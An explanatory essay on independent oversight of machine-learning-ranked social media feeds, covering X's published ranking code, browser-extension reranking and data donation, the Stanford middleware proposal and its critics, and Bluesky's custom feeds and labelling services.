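# Browser extensions, middleware and data donation as independent oversight of AI-ranked feeds

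## How feeds are ranked and where outsiders can step in

A feed is the ordered stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) or TikTok shows a user. Ranking software, now mostly machine learning, scores the posts a user could see and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The company that runs the platform controls who may inspect or change this software. Researchers, software makers, lawmakers and ordinary users have tried to inspect or change it from outside.

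Much of outsiders' work on feeds relies on middleware, which is third-party software between a user and a platform that filters, labels or reorders what the user sees. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) traces the current interest in middleware to a 2020 proposal from a Stanford working group. Middleware is often a browser extension, a small program that a user adds to a web browser and that can read and change the pages the user opens. In data donation, volunteers instead give researchers records of what a platform showed them or stored about them, without changing anyone's feed.

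The order of posts in a feed matters because it directs attention. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 US Reddit users screenshots of Reddit's popular-posts feed, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it to read by about 40%. Participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices. Position also made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post.

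### From candidate posts to a feed

Meta says it ranks the Facebook Feed because most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. A ranking system begins by gathering candidate posts, the limited set it will order. Facebook starts with an inventory of new posts and posts with new activity. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the source code that X released in 2025 and found that X gathers about 1,700 candidates each time a user opens its main "For You" feed.

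X's candidate posts come from both accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. The notes to X's published code (X, 2026) describe how the system finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

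Next comes prediction. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this user will react in various ways. X's notes list fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and following the author, along with unwelcome ones such as muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

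score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), most platforms score posts mainly by a weighted sum of predicted interactions. X is typical in giving welcome reactions positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities from the weights. A probability is a forecast that can be right or wrong, while a weight is the platform's judgement of how much a reaction is worth. In the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5 and a like 0.5. Under those weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like scores 0.42, and a post with no chance of a reply and a 70% chance of a like scores 0.35. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the forecasts and the like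 weight stay the same, the new reply weight lowers the first post's score to 0.25, below the second's.

Platforms often change their ranking weights, so an outsider's measurement of a ranking system can go out of date within weeks. X had already updated its weights file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, not long after the 2023 release. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, counted four changes to the penalty for a predicted "not interested" between August and about the start of December 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, he puts that weight at −43.2 before and −55.72 after.

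After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. X then mixes in advertisements and sends the result to the user's device.

### Four places to intervene

An outsider can access this process in four places: the platform's API, the data the platform sends to the browser, the page on the screen, and the records a user can export.

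An API is an interface through which other software can request data or actions from a platform. It gives middleware the deepest access, because middleware can use it to get information held only on the company's servers and to carry out actions there, such as unfollowing an account. Isaac Brickman calls this server-side access in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware*. On Bluesky, a social network with an open design, outside developers can build whole feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents one of them, MySky, which lets users see and change how their feed is ranked. The biggest commercial platforms offer much less. Hogg and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that most of them had not embraced middleware and that X had backtracked. Developers who build on an API depend on the platform's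 terms, and the platform can change those terms or close the API.

Outsiders can reorder a feed in the browser without the platform's permission. When someone opens a feed on a website, the browser requests posts and receives a batch of data containing each post's text, author, like and reply counts, and place in the order. If the user has allowed it, a browser extension can intercept this data and reorder the posts before the page displays them, so the feed looks ordinary but has a new order. Changing the order of posts after the platform has ranked them is called reranking. Researchers have used extensions this way to run field experiments on real feeds without the platforms' help.

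An extension can also wait until the posts are on the screen, then hide a post, cover it with a warning, label it or move it. Brickman calls this client-side access because it changes only what the user sees. A redesign of the page can break these extensions, but they record exactly what was in front of the user, including advertisements. Most scraping (collecting data automatically from web pages instead of through an API) also happens on the page.

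Both kinds of extension work in a web browser but not in the platform's phone app, where many people read their feeds. Users also have to place a good deal of trust in them, because an extension that can reorder a page can usually copy it too, and some extensions have stolen their users' conversations with AI assistants.

Exported records are separate from the live feed. Many platforms let users download a copy of the data the company holds about them, which users can pass to researchers. X added a new kind of record in August 2026. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, users who had posted at least ten times in the past month would be able to download a file showing any labels X had put on their account or posts. Social Media Today reported that X began with a test on a random group of accounts at least a year old. Such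 a file can reveal things that never appear on the screen, such as a label limiting a post's reach. But it contains only what the company chose to include, and downloading it doesn't change the feed.

### A reranking worked through

Suppose a platform sends a user four posts, A, B, C and D, in order of their engagement scores. A browser extension gives each post a hostility score as well, from 0 for friendly to 1 for very hostile, and then calculates:

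new score = engagement − 0.5 × hostility

| Post | Engagement | Hostility | New score | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |

The user now sees B, C, A, D. Post A is still the most engaging of the four, but its hostility lowers its score by 0.4 points and moves it from first place to third.

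Whoever writes the extension chooses the 0.5 in the formula. With any value below about 0.29, post A keeps first place and the extension changes nothing. With a value a little above 1, the completely friendly post C overtakes B. Choosing the value is the same sort of judgement that the platform makes when it sets its weights, so a user who installs the extension is relying on its developer's judgement instead of the platform's.

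The example also makes the extension's task easier than it would be in practice, because it supplies the engagement scores. A browser normally receives the ranked posts without the scores used to rank them, so a real reranker has to estimate engagement or use a post's original position as a rough substitute.

Suppose a fifth post, E, has an engagement score of 0.45 and no hostility. Under the new formula it would score 0.45 and come fourth, well ahead of D. But the platform ranked by engagement, stopped after four posts, and never sent E. A browser extension can rerank only the posts the platform sends, however many the platform considered on its own servers. It can push D down or delete it, but it cannot replace it with E.

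An extension that reranks a user's X feed may gradually change which candidate posts the user receives, because X predicts reactions from past behaviour and the user may like and reply to different posts in a reranked feed. The extension's developer cannot control this effect and would find it hard to measure.

### What stays hidden

Outsiders cannot see the posts that never reach a user or the model that makes the predictions, and publishing code only partly solves the second problem. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed in X's 2025 code and traced each decision back to its source. In thirteen places they could go no further because the release lacked something the running system needs, such as the ranking models, the real values of thirty weights, or the instructions that X's language model, Grok, uses to label posts.

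In 2023 anyone could read in X's code that a post from a subscriber with a blue checkmark had its score multiplied by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 X had stopped using those multipliers and instead passed the author's checkmark status to the ranking model as one input among many. Nobody can tell from that code alone whether the checkmark raises a post's score or by how much. The Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes this point more broadly about X's 2026 code: preferences that used to be in readable source code are now built into a trained model.

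X has since disclosed more. In May 2026 it released a small trained version of its ranking model that anyone can run, and in August it added the weights and much of the filtering code. These releases have narrowed some of the thirteen gaps. A harder problem is that outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

The third blind spot is other people's feeds. One user's browser contains only that user's feed, which cannot show whether a platform treats groups of people differently. To compare groups, researchers can recruit many volunteers or create synthetic accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a study that ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US election and compared each account's "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. The ranked feed gave left-leaning accounts about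 80% more toxic content than the chronological one, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant difference. However, synthetic accounts behave as their designers decided, so real users may see something different.

### Seeing, testing and changing

Overseeing a ranking system requires observing what it does, testing what a change to it would do, and getting a change made. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

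The synthetic accounts let outsiders observe a difference between two feeds, but not determine which part of the ranking system produced it or what would happen if X altered that part.

Answering those questions about a feed that does not exist yet requires a comparison, which the platform's own settings sometimes make possible. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and used a browser extension to collect what participants saw. Those assigned to the ranked feed used X more and moved toward more conservative policy priorities, according to the summary by Nature Asia (2026). Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on people's views. This second result is relevant to any demand that platforms turn ranking off, and observing feeds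 alone could not have produced it.

Outsiders have to build any ranking change that a platform's settings don't offer. A reranking extension changes the feed for volunteers who install it. Li and Gao instead used a simulation, rebuilding X's 2023 ranking system and testing different scoring rules on posts about the 2024 election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked much better. The result is a good reason for X to try the rule, but it comes from a simulation of X and its users. Platforms can run such experiments on their real users at any time, and a former leader of one at Instagram argues in Future's *Forget open source algorithms, focus on experiments instead* that disclosing those experiments would be more useful than publishing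 code.

Getting a ranking changed depends more on power than on knowledge. When X published its code in August 2026, its vice president of product, Keith Coleman, said the company's engineers would consider improvements submitted by the public, but X decides which ones to accept. To change the ranking for everybody, outsiders have to persuade the company or find a law, regulator or court that can compel it.

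Giving one user a feed they prefer is a fourth thing, and it is easy to mistake for oversight. The person with the extension in the example above gets B, C, A, D and may be much happier with it, but everyone else on the platform still gets A, B, C, D. Unless somebody records both orders and compares their effects, nobody learns anything about the ranking system, and the company has no reason to change it. Conversely, a data-donation project can expose a serious fault in a ranking system without changing any volunteer's feed.

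## The proposal for competing ranking services

In November 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues published the Stanford proposal as the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, through the university's Program on Democracy and the Internet. They worried more about how few companies were making decisions for so many people than about any particular decision by Facebook, Google or Twitter. They compared the platforms' political power to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us".

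Fukuyama explained the comparison in an interview with ProMarket (2020). Twitter had begun labelling President Trump's claims of a stolen election, and many people approved. But Fukuyama said they were relying on the judgement of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive. A conservative media empire might buy the company the next day and start labelling posts the other way. (Elon Musk bought it in 2022.) Fukuyama wanted safeguards that would work no matter who owned the platform.

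Fukuyama saw little hope in the usual remedies. He told ProMarket that breaking Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would solve the problem but was not politically or legally feasible. He thought extending antitrust law to political harms would give the next government a tool to use against its enemies. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) also ruled out a law against toxic content in the United States, because the First Amendment protects most false and hateful speech.

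Under the middleware proposal, platforms would go on storing and delivering posts, while competing companies would filter, label or rank them, and each user would choose a company. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who runs Stanford's program on platform regulation, imagines Disney offering a version of Facebook suitable for children, or a group affiliated with Black Lives Matter offering its own view of YouTube. She supports the idea, though she also wrote the most detailed list of its problems.

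Fukuyama did not expect a market like this to appear on its own. He wanted a law requiring platforms to open their APIs and share advertising revenue with middleware companies, and a new agency to settle the technical and financial terms. He thought something like this might begin to develop within four years, but it didn't, at least on the biggest commercial platforms.

Mike Masnick, a technology writer, had already proposed a more radical change in a 2019 essay, *Protocols, Not Platforms*. A protocol is a set of technical rules that any company can build on. Email works this way, so a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user even if the two have different spam filters. According to Hogg and colleagues' summary of the essay, Masnick wanted to rebuild social media around protocols to widen free expression. Under the Stanford plan, Facebook still controls access to the posts on its platform,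 so the plan depends on making Facebook cooperate. An open protocol removes that control, but most people's friends are still on Facebook.

The two ideas have since converged. Fukuyama, Keller, the recommender-system researcher Jonathan Stray and others contributed to a revised account of middleware by Hogg and colleagues, dated December 2024 and released in January 2025. They still want the big platforms to open up, but they also have high hopes for networks that use open protocols, such as Mastodon and Bluesky, where users can already choose some outside services.

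### How much of the ranking to hand over

The 2020 group left open how much middleware should do. At one extreme, the platform would become what Fukuyama called a "dumb pipe", and the middleware company would supply both the ranking and the user interface. At the other extreme, middleware would only add labels. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the example of NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

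By July 2021 Fukuyama had decided that only the lighter kind was politically feasible, since the companies would fight anything that threatened their whole business. Hogg and colleagues describe several versions in between:

| Version | Posts the service works with | Can it show posts the platform left out? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Those already in the user's feed | No | Judging posts quickly and well |
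| Reranking | Each batch the platform sends to the user | Only if it gets them elsewhere | Intercepting the batch |
| Narrow selection | Those from chosen accounts, or matching set filters | Yes, within that selection | Getting access to the selection |
| Full ranking on the service's own servers | All the posts the platform makes available | Yes | Network, storage and indexing costs; privacy |
| Full ranking on the platform's servers | The same, but without taking copies away | Yes | The platform has to build and run the system |

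Unlike the light version that Fukuyama settled for, a full ranking service could show a post that the platform never sent, such as E in the earlier worked example.

A second design choice is whether users can combine services. In the simplest arrangement, a user picks one company to do everything. Hogg and colleagues prefer services that people can mix, so that one labels hate speech, another checks facts and another orders the posts. This would let small organizations take part without building a ranking system. A medical board, for example, could confirm which accounts belong to real doctors. However, a user who misses an important post may have trouble finding out which service hid it.

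### Who accredits the services, and who pays

A middleware company could mislead its users, sell their data or rank posts on behalf of a hidden sponsor, so somebody has to decide which companies may connect to a platform. Hogg and colleagues discuss several models for this. Apple and Google vet the apps in their own stores. Volunteers and companies maintain shared lists of spammers that others can adopt. Industry bodies certify websites' security and privacy practices, sometimes with independent audits. Hogg and colleagues also suggest strict control over the few services that handle sensitive data and much looser control over the many that only rank or label content.

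Whoever accredits middleware can also exclude it. If platforms do the accrediting, Facebook would police its own competitors. If a government agency does it, the agency could be politicized. Fukuyama told ProMarket in 2020 that his group would have abandoned the plan if Trump had won that year's election, because a politicized agency would do what the president wanted. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so by Fukuyama's test this is a bad time to create the agency in the United States. Hogg and colleagues had already called a new agency perhaps the least feasible option and looked instead at giving existing regulators more authority.

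Funding middleware is also difficult. Fukuyama thought people would pay for it, but not enough to support many companies. Hogg and colleagues list other sources, including a share of the platform's advertising revenue, small payments for each use, donations, grants and rich backers. They acknowledge that billionaires who fund middleware could gain improper influence over public debate.

One company, Block Party, did find paying customers for a tool that protected Twitter users from harassment, which it offered in a free basic version and a paid one. It suspended the product in May 2023, after Twitter put its API behind a paywall. Block Party showed that some people will pay for relief from a serious problem, but not that millions would pay for a somewhat better feed. The suspension is also a warning to potential investors in any business that a platform can shut down.

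### Keller's objections and the replies

Keller raised four problems, beginning with whether an outside company could process a large platform's posts. She was cautiously optimistic. Fukuyama replied that nobody yet knew whether small companies could use AI to do it. Since then, language models that anyone can rent have made it much easier to judge a single post, but volume is still a problem. Hogg and colleagues estimate that people post perhaps 500 million items a day on X. A full ranking service would have to take them in continuously, index them, and choose among them in a fraction of a second whenever a user opened the app.

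They conclude that a small startup could not do this alone, but that several services could share the heavy work. On Bluesky, a few large indexers collect and organize the posts, and many small feed-makers build on the results. This works well on a network designed for it. On X or Facebook, a shared indexer would still need the company to hand over the posts. Reranking avoids this problem, but the platform still chooses the candidate posts.

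The size of the job also affects Keller's second question, how everyone would get paid. If judging one post costs a hundredth of a cent, a service that judges every post on X would spend $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, even with no customers. That is about $180 a year per subscriber with 100,000 subscribers, and less than $2 with 10 million. A service that judges only the posts X sends to its subscribers, say 300 a day each, would spend about $11 a year per subscriber, regardless of how many it had.

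The price per post is invented, but it doesn't affect which service is cheaper. The two cost the same at about 1.7 million subscribers (500 million divided by 300), and full ranking is cheaper only above that number. Small companies would therefore tend to offer light reranking, while a market in full ranking would favour a few very large companies, which is roughly the situation middleware was meant to end.

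Of Keller's four objections, the one about revenue still has no good reply. Fukuyama proposed making platforms share their advertising income. This would fund middleware companies, but the United States has no law requiring it, and it would give those companies the same reason as the platforms to keep people scrolling. Hogg and colleagues warn that providers competing for users' attention could reproduce many of the problems of existing platforms.

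The third objection is the cost of moderation. Facebook used tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and Keller doubted that small companies could match that. She suggested that they share the groundwork. For example, when a risqué Brazilian song goes viral, one organization could translate the lyrics and add them to a common database, and each middleware company could then decide how to treat the song. But she worried that facts and judgements are hard to separate, and that such a database might spread the big platforms' judgements to everyone else.

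Keller also recalled that in the early 2000s the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web with lists from third parties they trusted, such as a church or Planned Parenthood, but the third parties never turned up. The work was hard and thankless, and the association had given them no way to earn money from it. Bluesky's volunteer labellers have had similar trouble. Hogg and colleagues report that some teams struggled with the number of requests and others broke up over disagreements.

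Fukuyama replied that the platforms should keep most of this work. They would still filter out pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, and middleware would handle only political content. This answers the objection about cost, but it leaves the platforms with much of the power that worried him, because somebody has to decide which posts are political, and posts the platform removes never reach the middleware. Fukuyama acknowledged this problem, mentioning reports that platforms had suppressed pro-Palestinian posts and critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and said that the question of removals needed much more thought.

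Keller's last objection is about the privacy of people who never chose middleware. A Facebook user can let a ranking service read her own private posts, but her feed also contains photographs that her cousin shared with only a few friends. If the service can read those too, they go to a company the cousin has never heard of. Keller compares this to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which an outside company obtained Facebook users' data through their friends.

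According to Keller, Fukuyama originally held that middleware should not see friends' private posts. This protects those friends' privacy but makes the service much less useful. Keller cites data in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom had public statuses, so a ranking service might miss posts from more than 80% of a user's friends. The rule would limit a ranking service much less on Twitter, where only about 13% of posts were private.

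Hogg and colleagues offer a better answer, in which the platform runs the ranking company's software on its own servers. In principle this solves the privacy problem, because the ranking company would never see anybody's data. But the platform would have to build something like a cloud-computing business for its competitors, which Hogg and colleagues think is unlikely unless the platform can profit from it or a law requires it. The ranking companies' software would also be running on servers owned by a competitor.

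Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people expect in a given setting. People already expect a platform to use their posts to fill their friends' feeds. Singh argues that a middleware company does not violate anyone's privacy if it uses the posts only for that purpose. That may be right for a company that keeps its word, but the people whose posts it uses have no way of checking. Singh accepts that the scheme needs a federal privacy law, which the United States did not have when she wrote, and perhaps licences or audits as well.

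### Echo chambers

Middleware would allow people to choose bad feeds. Critics of the Stanford proposal argued that it would do nothing to stop conspiracy theories and hate speech, and might help them spread. When ProMarket asked about free speech, Fukuyama raised this objection himself and agreed that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory would probably get a QAnon feed. He argued that neither governments nor companies can legitimately suppress lawful speech, and that the real danger is a platform broadcasting such material to tens of millions of people. He hoped middleware would keep it in a "very small dark corner of the internet".

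The argument about legitimacy is serious, and anyone who rejects it has to say who should do the suppressing. But it is only a hope that extreme feeds would stay in a small dark corner, because neither Fukuyama nor his critics had evidence about how many people would choose one. Singh thinks middleware would at least protect people who now come across extremist posts without looking for them. She also notes that research on social media and echo chambers has had inconsistent results. The seven-week experiment on X described in the previous section found that a ranked feed can change people's political priorities, which is a reason not to dismiss the worry.

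Some of the harm would fall on people who had not chosen the feed. Middleware can hide a threatening post from its target, but everyone else can still see it, and other users may choose services that let abuse through. Fact-checks would also reach fewer people, because a platform can show a warning label to all its users, while a middleware company can reach only those who sign up. Many of the people most likely to believe a false story would not sign up for a fact-checker.

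Hogg and colleagues propose measuring whether each service tends to connect people across political divides or push them apart. Regulators or a standards body could then warn users about services that score badly, pay more to those that score well, and in extreme cases bar the worst. This might work, but a central body would again be deciding what a good feed looks like. Hogg and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest giving the most controversial decisions to panels of ordinary citizens. The more these measures do to prevent echo chambers, the less freedom middleware companies have to differ from one another, and the Stanford proposal was meant to give them that freedom.

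### Singh's case for taking ranking away from platforms

Singh, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks middleware will fail unless the law goes further than Fukuyama proposed. She wants the law to make platforms give every middleware company access to their APIs on the same terms, and to ban platforms from offering any ranking system of their own. Facebook would store people's posts, and other companies would rank them.

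The case for equal access is based on how platforms have treated outside developers. According to Singh, when Google launched a rival social network, Google+, Facebook barred apps that used its APIs from connecting to competing networks. After Twitter bought the video service Vine, Facebook changed its API so that Vine's users could no longer upload their videos to Facebook. Twitter and Reddit have both started charging for access to their APIs.

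Singh doubts that a simple rule against discrimination would be enough. A platform could always find technical reasons why its own ranking worked a little better than everyone else's, and a regulator would have to inspect every change to the API. Even if the platform fully complied, most users might stay with its ranking out of habit or because they were tired of making choices. A ban would remove both problems.

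Singh's ban would also take away something that many people may like. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that most users rarely change their default settings. These users may be stuck with a feed they dislike, be content with it, or never have thought about it, and nobody can tell which from their settings alone. If many are content, the ban would make them worse off in order to help people who want something else.

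Singh concedes that third-party feeds might be clunky at first, but argues that similar structural changes have brought benefits before. Her main example is the breakup of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, which made the telephone system less efficient for a time but allowed new industries to develop. She cites a study which found that, after the breakup, patenting in the fields where AT&T's Bell companies had been active rose by 19% a year relative to similar fields where Bell had not been active. The study is evidence that monopolies can hold back invention, though Singh admits that cause and effect are hard to prove. It provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the feeds that replaced Facebook's.

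Another of Singh's examples weakens her case. In 2009 the European Commission accepted Microsoft's commitment to show European computer users a screen for choosing a web browser. Microsoft lost its dominance in browsers, but this also happened in countries without the screen, so Singh concludes that offering people a choice achieves little. But a ban on platform ranking would force everyone to choose a ranking service, including people who don't want to, unless somebody chose for them. Whoever picked the default service for new Facebook users would have much of the power that Singh wants to take from Facebook.

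The ban would also be harder to defend in an American court. Hogg and colleagues explain that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most Supreme Court justices indicated that platforms have a constitutional right to apply their own editorial policies to their main feeds. They think a middleware law might still survive, partly because platforms could still offer their own ranking alongside the others, a defence that would not be available for Singh's plan.

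Singh is right about equal access, since middleware can't survive on a big platform without it. The ban is a much larger step, and there is little evidence for it. A regulator could first require equal access, measure how many people switch and monitor whether the platform complies, and consider a ban only if it doesn't. If the platform complies and most people still keep its feed, the case for a ban would be weak.

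### A check on power, but only partly oversight

Fukuyama described a modest aim for middleware. "We just want to reduce that power," he told Stanford HAI, adding that he did not want to create a new power that would cleanse political debate of falsehoods. People could switch to middleware, as they could to a reranking extension, without anybody learning how Facebook's own ranking works. But a market of competing services could put pressure on Facebook that a single extension cannot. If enough people switched, or seemed likely to, Facebook would have a reason to improve the feed for those who stayed.

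Singh also expects a market to produce openness, because ranking companies would have to explain their systems to win customers. They might show the same feed under several ranking systems side by side, or let people test whether a particular post would get through. Some companies probably would do this, but competition encourages them to disclose the information that attracts customers, and few customers will ask whether a service treats two groups of people differently. If ten secret ranking systems replaced one, outsiders would have ten to inspect. Singh herself warns that competition could lead ranking companies to collect ever more personal data.

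A full-ranking service with access to all of a platform's public posts could help oversight by comparing them with the posts the platform's own ranking showed a consenting user. This would reveal much of what the platform had left out, which labelling and reranking cannot do. Researchers with the same access could make the comparison without selling a feed, because it does not depend on competition between ranking companies.

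## Bluesky's custom feeds and tools that rank by chosen values

Bluesky invites outsiders to do much of what the Stanford group wanted to require Facebook to allow by law. Since 2023, anyone has been able to write a ranking system for Bluesky, called a "custom feed", which users can add to their app. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this the first large-scale example of middleware for ranking feeds. Bluesky is still small compared with Facebook. It reported 41.4 million users at the end of 2025 (Bluesky, 2026), and *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) puts the number active on a given day at just over 1 million.

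### How a custom feed reaches the screen

Bluesky runs on the open AT Protocol, which separates jobs a platform normally does together. A data server, usually one of Bluesky's own, stores each user's posts, likes and follows. A relay gathers new records from all the servers into a single public stream called the firehose, which anyone can read for free.

A custom feed comes from an outside program called a feed generator. Most generators read the firehose and store the posts they might later show. They don't have to store much. According to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, the official guide for developers, most can delete anything older than 48 hours. When a user opens the feed, four things happen:

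1. The user's app requests the feed from the AppView, the service that indexes Bluesky's posts and supplies them to the app.
2. The AppView looks up the feed generator's address and sends it a request that identifies the user.
3. The generator returns a "skeleton", which is an ordered list of post identifiers without any text or pictures.
4. The AppView fills in the text, authors, pictures and like counts, and sends the finished feed to the app.

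Bluesky puts no constraints on the list of posts a feed generator returns. A generator can send everyone the same ten posts or rank posts differently for each person. Unlike a browser extension, it can choose from everything in the firehose. Because the ranking happens on a server, custom feeds work in the phone app.

Paper Skygest, which Greenwood and Garg launched from Cornell Tech in March 2025, is a fairly simple custom feed. It picks out posts that link to a site hosting research papers, or that contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. It then shows each user the ones from accounts they follow, newest first.

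More ambitious feeds can also be cheap to run. The For You feed finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else those people have liked recently. In *serving the for you feed*, the feed's developer, Spacecowboy, describes running it from a living room. Willison (2026) reported in April that around 72,000 people used it and that the server was a gaming PC.

This partly answers Keller's doubt about whether small outsiders could process a platform's posts, but Bluesky has far fewer posts than X. Bluesky users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or about 3.9 million a day. Hogg and colleagues estimate that X gets roughly 130 times as many.

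### Labelling services

Outsiders can also add moderation. A labelling service, or labeller, reads the firehose or takes reports from users, and attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. It publishes these labels in its own public stream. Subscribers can have the app hide posts with a given label, put a warning over them, or ignore the label. One of the feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed built a popular labeller for AI-generated images. Other people who run feeds connect them to labellers to keep out spam or misinformation. Hogg and colleagues hoped for this kind of mixing.

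Bluesky runs its own labeller, which is on by default for every user. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that other labellers have limited reach because people have to find and subscribe to them. Bluesky also runs labellers for five countries to comply with local law, and users there cannot change the settings. Those labellers had issued only 115 labels in the data Singh and colleagues collected. Still, Bluesky decides what to take down from its own app, much as Fukuyama proposed that platforms should.

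### Many feeds, few followers

In early 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds made by 41,955 people. Bluesky does not publish who views a feed or pins it to their app, so the researchers counted each feed's likes. About 44% of the feeds had no likes, and the rest had a median of three. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes, and the most popular had 50,757.

Likes are a poor measure of use, because people can read a feed every day without liking it, or like it once and never come back. But other evidence also suggests that most feeds have little or no audience. In 79% of feeds, the researchers found nobody who had liked both the feed and one of its recent posts.

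Nobody outside Bluesky can count how many people stay with the default feeds, but likes on custom feeds give a rough idea. The researchers found 33.2 million accounts and a total of 1.32 million likes on custom feeds, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked one, even if every like came from a different person. The share that has used one could be higher. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, a page advertising a popular tool for building feeds, lists 12 million users, which would be more than a quarter of everyone on Bluesky. That is hard to reconcile with the likes unless it includes people who opened a Graze feed once.

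Custom feeds are hard to find, so low use may not mean low interest. Several creators told Zhou and colleagues that new users don't know the feeds exist. One complained that the app's list of feeds showed newcomers the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people about feeds. Paper Skygest grew almost entirely by word of mouth.

Bluesky's own Discover feed also had better data, because Bluesky could see what people clicked on and viewed, while outside developers could see little more than likes. The company recently began sharing detailed interaction data with feed developers. This should help them compete, though one developer of a feed-building tool wished that nobody collected the data at all.

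Bluesky can also change the experience of people who have never chosen anything. In October 2025 it began putting replies that seemed toxic behind an extra click, a change that reached more users at once than any feed generator or outside labeller could have. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%, though this may be partly because people didn't report replies they no longer saw.

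The custom feeds with large audiences are similar to the feeds on bigger platforms. By September 2026 the most liked custom feed was For You, which personalizes posts using likes. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky, which gives users control over its ranking, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August. MySky's ranking depends partly on whether a post seems constructive and partly on which authors and topics the user has engaged with before. Many people who leave the default feed apparently still want software to work out what they like.

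### Hobbyists and their bills

Volunteers run most of Bluesky's custom feed system. Of the 24 feed creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, 21 used one of a few outside tools and three had built their own systems. Nearly all the feeds relied on matching keywords, and some creators did not fully understand their own keyword filters and avoided changing them. SkyFeed alone hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. The developers of these tools therefore have a lot of influence over what a custom feed can do.

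One developer, whose free tool hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 donors and once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky. The donations covered most of the server costs until use surged around the 2024 US elections. Another tool, Bluesky Feed Creator, charges for advanced features and inserts an advertisement for itself every 100 posts.

Graze lets feed creators sell advertising. About 2% of posts in one of Bluesky's largest news feeds are advertisements. Its creator estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year and gave away roughly half. Keller asked how middleware companies would get paid, and these earnings are not encouraging. If one of the biggest feeds earns so little, very few people could make a living from a smaller one.

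Creators disagreed about whether they should earn money from their feeds. Some objected to making money from other people's artwork, while others thought whoever maintained a feed had a right to ask for a few dollars. Bluesky is testing a tool that may reduce the work involved in making feeds. According to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, people will be able to create a feed by typing what they want in ordinary language.

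Feeds can also change without warning. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that somebody could quietly buy a popular feed and use it to promote an agenda. Fukuyama had the same worry about the sale of Twitter, on a much larger scale. Users can easily leave a custom feed, but they have to notice the change first, and most creators publish nothing about how their feeds work. Publishing the exact keywords would help users check, but it would also show spammers which words to put in their posts.

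Users sent Bluesky nearly 10 million reports in 2025, and only 7,338 were about custom feeds. This is somewhat reassuring about deceptive feeds but very little reassurance about echo chambers, because people who enjoy an extreme feed have no reason to report it.

### What open data lets researchers study

Singh and colleagues used Bluesky's public data to audit the platform's own labeller. They gathered its labels on 10.7 million posts from 2025 and measured how long each label took to appear. The median was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", so software almost certainly applies the "porn" labels, while people probably help apply the "rude" ones.

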